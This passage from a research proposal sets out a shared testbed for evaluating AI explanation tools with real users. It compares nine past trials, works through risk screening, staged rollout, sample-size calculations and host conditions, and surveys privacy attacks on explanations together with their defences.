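Letting outsiders control the analysis does little good if only the host can see the original records. The 2020 team planned to share data with identifying details removed, which lets others repeat the calculations but not check what Meta left out. King and Persily suggested that researchers handling the most sensitive data could work in a secure company facility, physical or virtual, under constant monitoring. An independent analyst with that access could check a sample of records without taking any away.

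A public record of changes would have prevented much of the dispute over the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures. A useful record would give the date of each change, what it did and which groups it affected. If immediate publication would help people get around a safety measure, the host could give the details to an independent observer at once and publish them later. Trials of explanations should follow the same rule. If an update made the underlying model more accurate halfway through a trial, users would have fewer mistakes to catch, and a useful explanation could appear to have stopped working.

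## What a shared testbed would need

Each of the nine cases supplies only part of what a shared testbed for interpretability tools would need. For example, Facebook had millions of users but limited what academics could change, while the fraud researchers ran a careful test on only three analysts.

### The nine cases compared

| Case | Users | Worst likely harm | Who is admitted | Who controls the results | What it measured | Did it last? |
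|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedzai fraud experiments | Three fraud analysts | Almost none, on past payments | Feedzai and its partners | The research teams, including Feedzai staff | Accuracy, speed, money lost | Two experiments |
| DARPA programme | Mostly unsupervised online participants, some experts | Little, in simulated tasks | Teams that DARPA funded | The teams and DARPA | Preference, understanding, performance | Ended in 2021 |
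| Shared models and planted flaws | Researchers and AI agents | Little, since nobody relies on the flawed models | Almost anyone, for some services | The researchers | Whether tools find known flaws | Main services still running |
| MovieLens and POPROX | Film fans and newsletter readers | A wasted evening or an offensive preview | Mainly US researchers (POPROX) | The research teams | Ratings, clicks, surveys | Yes, unlike most commercial living labs |
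| Wikipedia | Volunteer patrollers | A newcomer leaves for good | Researchers the community accepts | Researchers, with community limits on reuse | Agreement with editors' labels | Yes, though the models changed |
| ASSISTments | Pupils | A poorer lesson | Outside researchers with ethics clearance | The researchers | Learning within an assignment | Yes, since 2005 |
| European facilities and Open Loop | Farmers, clinicians, companies | A sick animal or patient goes untreated | Mainly small companies | The customer, or Meta | Product quality, ease of following guidance | Subsidies run to 2027; Open Loop's trial is over |
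| AI Airlock | Clinicians | Harm to a patient, if used live | About one applicant in seven or eight | Companies run most tests; the regulator reports | Accuracy, and opinions of explanations | Third phase opened in 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram studies | Tens of thousands of users | Influence on voters | Invited academics | Academics, within Meta's limits | Attitudes and behaviour | Tied to one election |

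A shared testbed would run tests like the second fraud experiment on a platform like ASSISTments. The fraud experiment is the best model for the test because the intended users made decisions that researchers could score, with placebos for comparison. ASSISTments is the best model for the organisation because it admits outsiders under standard rules, and pupils would be using it anyway.

Companies with a product to protect tend to control results most tightly. That is a reason to look for the first hosts among libraries, universities and public services, even though companies have more users.

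### Which tasks are low-risk

A host should put four questions to any task before letting researchers in:

- How bad is the worst plausible mistake, and who suffers it?
- Can somebody undo the mistake, including its effect on the person concerned?
- Would anyone notice within days without looking for it?
- Does a person make the decision, with enough time and authority to overrule the AI?

A task should pass each test separately. Harm that is small on each occasion can add up if nobody notices it for a year.

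The power to overrule is the weakest protection. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people hard questions about films and let them decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could consult an AI declined 3% of the time. They mostly didn't ignore the AI's answers, although they were free to do so and every answer was wrong.

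Some explanations may make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In the pilot study *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with feature-based explanations, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome. A pilot can't establish the size of the effect, but a host should plan for explanations that do harm as well as those that have no effect.

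Assigning subject headings to library books passes most of the tests. An AI could suggest headings for a new book, and a cataloguer could accept or change them. A wrong heading makes the book harder to find, but staff can correct it in a minute. However, a reader who never finds a book doesn't know to complain, so a mistake could go unnoticed for years, and other libraries may copy the record in the meantime. The task becomes low-risk if a second cataloguer checks a random sample of records each week and the library keeps trial records out of shared catalogues until that week's check is done.

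The *Concept Note* from the Center for Research Libraries (CRL) proposes a testbed for this kind of work. Many of CRL's member libraries lack the staff or the tolerance for risk to experiment alone. CRL would compare AI tools on real collections, agree in advance when to stop, and document failures as carefully as successes. The note is a proposal and covers AI tools in general, but CRL is a promising host for tests of explanations because it already wants to run comparisons.

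Flagging Wikipedia edits does better on speed, because every edit is public and other editors will often see a bad decision. It fails on reversibility when a newcomer stops editing after a wrongful revert. Past edits pass all four tests. For live edits, a second patroller should check the edit before anyone reverts a newcomer based on the AI's score.

On an IT help desk, an AI could suggest which team should handle each ticket and how urgent it is. A misdirected ticket usually reaches people who can't deal with it, and they pass it on. This delays the ticket by a few hours and leaves a record that researchers can use as a rough measure of errors. The dangerous mistake is marking an urgent ticket as routine, such as a report of a security breach or a fault in a hospital's systems. The host would have to identify urgent tickets by its ordinary rules and keep them out of the trial. With those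 tickets excluded, the help desk looks like the best of the three for live work.

### From past cases to live use

Even a low-risk task shouldn't begin with live decisions. Hospitals often introduce AI in stages, and a help desk could do the same:

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Staff judge past tickets whose outcomes researchers know | Whether an explanation changes decisions | Staff do no better than with a placebo, or follow more wrong suggestions |
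| Shadow mode | The model and tool run on live tickets, but nobody on duty sees the output | Whether both work on current data, and fast enough | The model does clearly worse than in replay, or explanations arrive too late |
| Advice | Staff see explanations on a random half of tickets, and a colleague checks before anyone acts | Whether the effect survives a normal working day | Errors pass a limit set in advance |
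| Live use | Staff act without the second check, and researchers audit a sample | Whether the effect lasts for months | Errors rise, or staff almost stop overruling the AI |

Shadow mode can catch failures that tests on past cases miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection. They then ran it on new patients for five months without telling the doctors its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

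The model did worse on the new patients mainly because of the image format. The original pictures were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team had also suspected the new patients' ages or which kidney was affected, but adding those facts barely helped. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 on another group of new patients.

The software also drew heatmaps of the areas that mattered to each prediction. If doctors had tested the heatmaps during the first silent trial, they would have been judging explanations of a broken model.

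In shadow mode, researchers can check whether an explanation tool keeps up with incoming tickets and whether changing an input it identifies as important changes the output. To learn how people respond, the host could also give the same day's tickets to a few off-duty staff whose decisions don't count. That would combine current data with real users at little risk.

Shadow mode also makes approval easier. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that hid its AI's output from radiologists. Because nothing changed for patients, hospital managers could approve it as a service evaluation. The rules can be stricter, though. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an American ethics board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device, and researchers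 must test it on deliberately difficult images before moving on.

Stopping rules should include numerical thresholds. Suppose staff normally misdirect 20 tickets in 100. The host could stop the advice stage if 30 or more of the first 100 tickets with explanations are misdirected. If we treat the tickets as independent, that rule would stop a harmless tool about once in 100 trials. If a tool raised the error rate to 35%, the rule would stop it nearly nine times in ten, but if the rate rose only to 25%, it would do so about one time in seven. Detecting smaller harms therefore requires later checks with more tickets. Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, so the plan should fix the number of checks. Someone other than the researchers should have the authority to stop the trial.

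Hospitals have no settled practice here for a testbed to copy. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how silent trials are run and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor and retire models in routine use. There is more guidance for the advice stage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for early clinical trials that covers usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for a larger trial, all of which would suit a help desk too.

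### Would people behave differently if more were at stake?

The main objection to a low-risk testbed is that people behave differently when less is at stake. Someone sorting help-desk tickets may skim an explanation that a doctor would study, or follow advice that a doctor would question. If so, the tool that performs best on a help desk could be the wrong choice for a hospital.

Stakes seem to affect how people use AI advice, but the evidence is mixed on how. In Marcoccia and colleagues' later experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In one of these experiments, participants with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without, and answered correctly 16% of the time rather than 11%. Both groups did worse than people with no access to the AI, who were right about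 27% of the time.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found nearly the reverse. He asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For some, the disease was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus was at risk. For the others, it was mild and the bonus was £1.50. The high-stakes group spent longer on each case with the AI's help but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The study is small, and the higher stakes may not have felt much higher, since both groups gave the task the same median importance rating, 5 out of 5.

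*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 143 students chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should do a job. They knew the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. For recipes, dating and weather forecasts, 70.8% chose the algorithm. For driving, medical scans and criminal cases, only 50.7% did. Success paid the students €4 in every scenario, so the difference shows the effect of imagined consequences for other people, though the serious jobs also differed from the trivial ones in other ways, such as how familiar they were.

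These results don't provide a correction that a testbed could apply, such as assuming that doctors rely on AI a fifth less than help-desk staff. None of the three studies compared explanations either, so they can't show whether higher stakes change the ranking of tools, which is what matters most for a testbed.

The testbed could check whether personal stakes change a tool's effect by giving participants something to lose without endangering anyone else. For example, it could offer an accuracy bonus to half the staff replaying old tickets. If the same tool performed best with and without the bonus, that result would be more credible. This is expensive, because detecting a difference in a tool's effect between the two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting a tool effect of the same size. Fear of losing a bonus is also different from fear of hurting a patient.

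A testbed could also make people pay attention to explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing people to engage with an explanation can reduce their reliance on wrong advice. The testbed could require one group of staff to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. If a tool helped only that group, its explanations probably contain something useful that people normally skip, and the tool might do better where people have more reason to read them.

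The testbed should also draw weaker conclusions when staff ignore an explanation than when the explanation is wrong. An explanation that names the wrong cause of a prediction will be wrong in a hospital too, but staff there may not ignore the same explanations. Tools that do well should then be tested on past cases at a high-stakes host before anyone recommends them there.

### How many people a comparison needs

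The strongest practical argument for sharing is the number of people a convincing test requires. Suppose staff make the right decision 80% of the time without explanations, and researchers want to detect a rise to 85%. The usual calculation goes like this:

1. Work out how much single decisions vary. For a decision that people get right 80% of the time, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. At 85% it is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Together they make 0.2875.
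2. Divide by the square of the difference, 0.05² = 0.0025. The answer is 115. Because of the square, an effect half as large needs about four times as many decisions.
3. Multiply by (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 902 decisions in each arm.
4. Allow for each analyst making many decisions. A hundred decisions by one person say less than one decision each by a hundred people, because a good analyst is good every time. If 5% of the variation lies between analysts (an intra-analyst correlation of 0.05), the correction for 100 decisions each is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, known as the design effect.
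5. Multiply 902 by 5.95 to get about 5,370 decisions. At 100 per analyst, that takes 54 analysts in each arm, or 270 for a comparison of four tools with no explanation.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, though not an extreme one. It means that analysts' true accuracy typically differs from 80% by about nine percentage points. Before the trial, a host could estimate the actual correlation from its records.

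Having each analyst make more decisions would barely reduce the number of analysts the trial needs. With 200 decisions each instead of 100, it would still need 50 analysts per arm. Even with unlimited decisions it would need about 45, because the differences between analysts would remain.

Four research groups working separately would each need 54 analysts with their tool and 54 without, or 432 in all. If they shared one comparison arm of 54 analysts without a tool, they would need 270. They would also get results on the same task at the same time, so they could compare the tools. A research group that joined a year later would need a new comparison arm, since the model, the staff and the tickets might have changed.

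Letting each analyst try several tools reduces the sample needed by far more. If every analyst makes 20 decisions with each of the four tools and 20 with none, a good analyst raises the results in every arm equally, so the differences between people largely cancel out. The trial then needs about 902 × 0.95 = 857 decisions per arm, which 43 analysts could supply. This assumes each tool helps everyone by about the same amount. If some people gain a lot and others lose, the trial needs more decisions.

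When each analyst uses every tool, one tool can affect the results of the next. An analyst who learns from a good explanation that the model is unreliable on printer tickets will remember that after the explanation is gone. The comparison arm would then look better than it should, and the tool would look worse. People also get faster with practice and careless when tired. Researchers can give analysts the tools in different orders, so each tool comes first equally often. With 45 analysts, nine would start in each arm. This evens out the effects of practice and tiredness, but analysts still remember what they learned from earlier tools. A sensible compromise is to use the shared-analyst design to choose one or two good tools, then test those with separate groups of analysts.

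All these numbers may be too optimistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. If the starting share were 80%, detecting a 2.1-point gain would take 325 analysts per arm, and detecting a 3.8-point gain would take 96.

An average can also hide the most important result, whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes. In the same study, explanations raised the average but didn't help with this. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so they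 appeared to have no effect overall.

A testbed should therefore report the two kinds of case separately and have enough of each. If the AI is wrong on 20 of each analyst's 100 tickets, detecting a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of mistakes caught takes about 150 analysts per arm. Testing four tools against the same comparison arm also gives four chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction raises the number of analysts needed from the original 270 to 385. Very few organisations have that many people in one job, so several hosts would probably have to run the same task.

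### Who could be a host

These numbers, and the problems the nine cases ran into, suggest six conditions for hosts. Each one keeps somebody out:

| Condition | Why it matters | Who it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that recurs and has a measurable outcome | Researchers need many scored decisions | Planners, designers and others whose choices are rare or have no agreed answer |
| Enough users | A few analysts can't show a modest effect | Small firms and most charities |
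| A model that researchers can open | Tools that study a model's internals need its weights | Organisations that rent AI from a supplier |
| Rights to use the data | Researchers need to repeat and check the work | Many hospitals and banks, at least at first |
| Independent ethics review | Staff and members of the public carry the risks | Organisations with no review board |
| No veto on results | Otherwise only good news gets out | Companies that treat every test as confidential |

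Some of these exclusions are avoidable. Small organisations that do the same job could join as a group, although differences between sites would mean more people were needed. A central ethics board could serve hosts that have none. A host that rents its AI could still test tools that need only inputs and outputs.

The conditions on data and the veto are harder to relax. Without them, outsiders would have to take the host's word for what happened, as in the least satisfactory arrangements in the table. The veto rule also needs the safeguards that the Facebook studies lacked, such as a public record of changes to the system.

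Staff, like customers, need protection. An experiment that scores every decision also produces a ranking of employees, even if nobody wanted one. The host's managers should see only group results, and staff should be able to refuse to take part without their employer knowing. These rules will put off some managers, who might have seen the scores as a benefit.

Hosts should also record background conditions during each trial. *Test Beds*, a guide to trials of new technology, describes Cleveland's water testbeds, which collect data on eleven such conditions, including rainfall and water temperature, so that developers can separate their device's performance from the effect of the weather. A help desk hosting a trial would record the model version, the number of tickets and the number of people on shift.

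### What to ask of researchers

Researchers should arrive with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "Staff who see our explanations will catch at least five more wrong suggestions in every hundred." Everyone can agree beforehand what would count against that claim, while "Our tool makes the model more transparent" is too vague for that. This condition excludes exploratory research, including much of the work that Bau defends. The exclusion seems right for a testbed whose scarcest resource is other people's time, and researchers who don't yet know what their method is good for can still use models with planted flaws.

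They should also bring working code. New York's testbed for city technology scores products on maintenance and durability as well as accuracy, according to *Test Beds*, and an interpretability tool needs the same scrutiny. If it fails whenever the host updates its software, staff will stop using it even if its explanations are good. Groups without a software engineer would struggle to qualify, so the testbed should employ one or two. It could also ask for results from a cheaper test first, with simulated users or planted flaws.

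Finally, researchers need a plan for dealing with harm that covers who a misleading explanation could hurt, how anyone would find out, and what they would do about it. For a heading in a library catalogue, the plan might take a paragraph. If researchers can't write that paragraph, they probably don't understand the task well enough to test a tool on it.

### What explanations can leak

An explanation reveals more about a model and its data than a prediction does, and a testbed shows outsiders many explanations. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to reconstruct people's private data, find out whose records the model was trained on, or copy the model.

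A simple credit score illustrates reconstruction. Suppose the score adds half a point for every £1,000 of income, and the average income is £30,000. If a customer's explanation shows that income added 5 points, the customer earns £10,000 more than average, or £40,000. Anyone who knows the formula and the average can work this out without seeing the application. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study that recovered inputs exactly from the Shapley values of a simple model of this kind. Reconstruction is less exact for complicated models.

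An attacker can look for signs that a record was in a model's training data. Models are often more confident about cases they were trained on, so small changes to those cases barely alter the output, and the scores in a feature attribution vary less. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of information about whether a record was in the training data. This leak matters most when a person's presence in the data is itself a secret, as it would be for patients of an addiction clinic.

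Model copying is a bigger concern for companies than for their customers. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome, such as the same applicant with a smaller loan. Each one shows where the model's dividing line between outcomes runs, so an outsider with enough of them can reconstruct that line. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, built faithful copies with few queries. Oksuz and colleagues report that in one of these tests, a copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, exactly reconstructed models made of decision trees. Feedzai's fraud model was a random forest, one of the types their method can reconstruct.

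The danger varies a lot. Some attacks in Oksuz and colleagues' review did little better than guessing on certain datasets, and the review concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reduced leaks about training records by 46.5% to 95% by adding noise, limiting extreme scores or hiding some scores. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Those tests used standard image collections, so a host with written tickets would have to repeat them and check that its staff could still use the altered explanations. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports evidence that better feature-based explanations can leak more.

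Limiting how many questions outsiders can ask the model would slow attempts to copy it, but it wouldn't protect a customer whose explanation appears as an example in a published paper. Researchers should therefore work on the host's computers and take away only summary results. An independent person should check any example before publication, because a host doing the check could cite privacy to block publication.

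These rules would also exclude researchers with no institution to sign a data agreement and groups whose tools send each case to an outside company's language model. Secure access takes time to arrange, which is hard on students and anyone with a short grant.

The easiest way to protect privacy is to choose data that contains little private information. Decisions about help-desk tickets carry little risk, but the tickets are a poor choice for privacy because people put names, complaints and sometimes passwords in them. A library's catalogue records describe books and are mostly public already, so a first testbed could open them to almost anyone.
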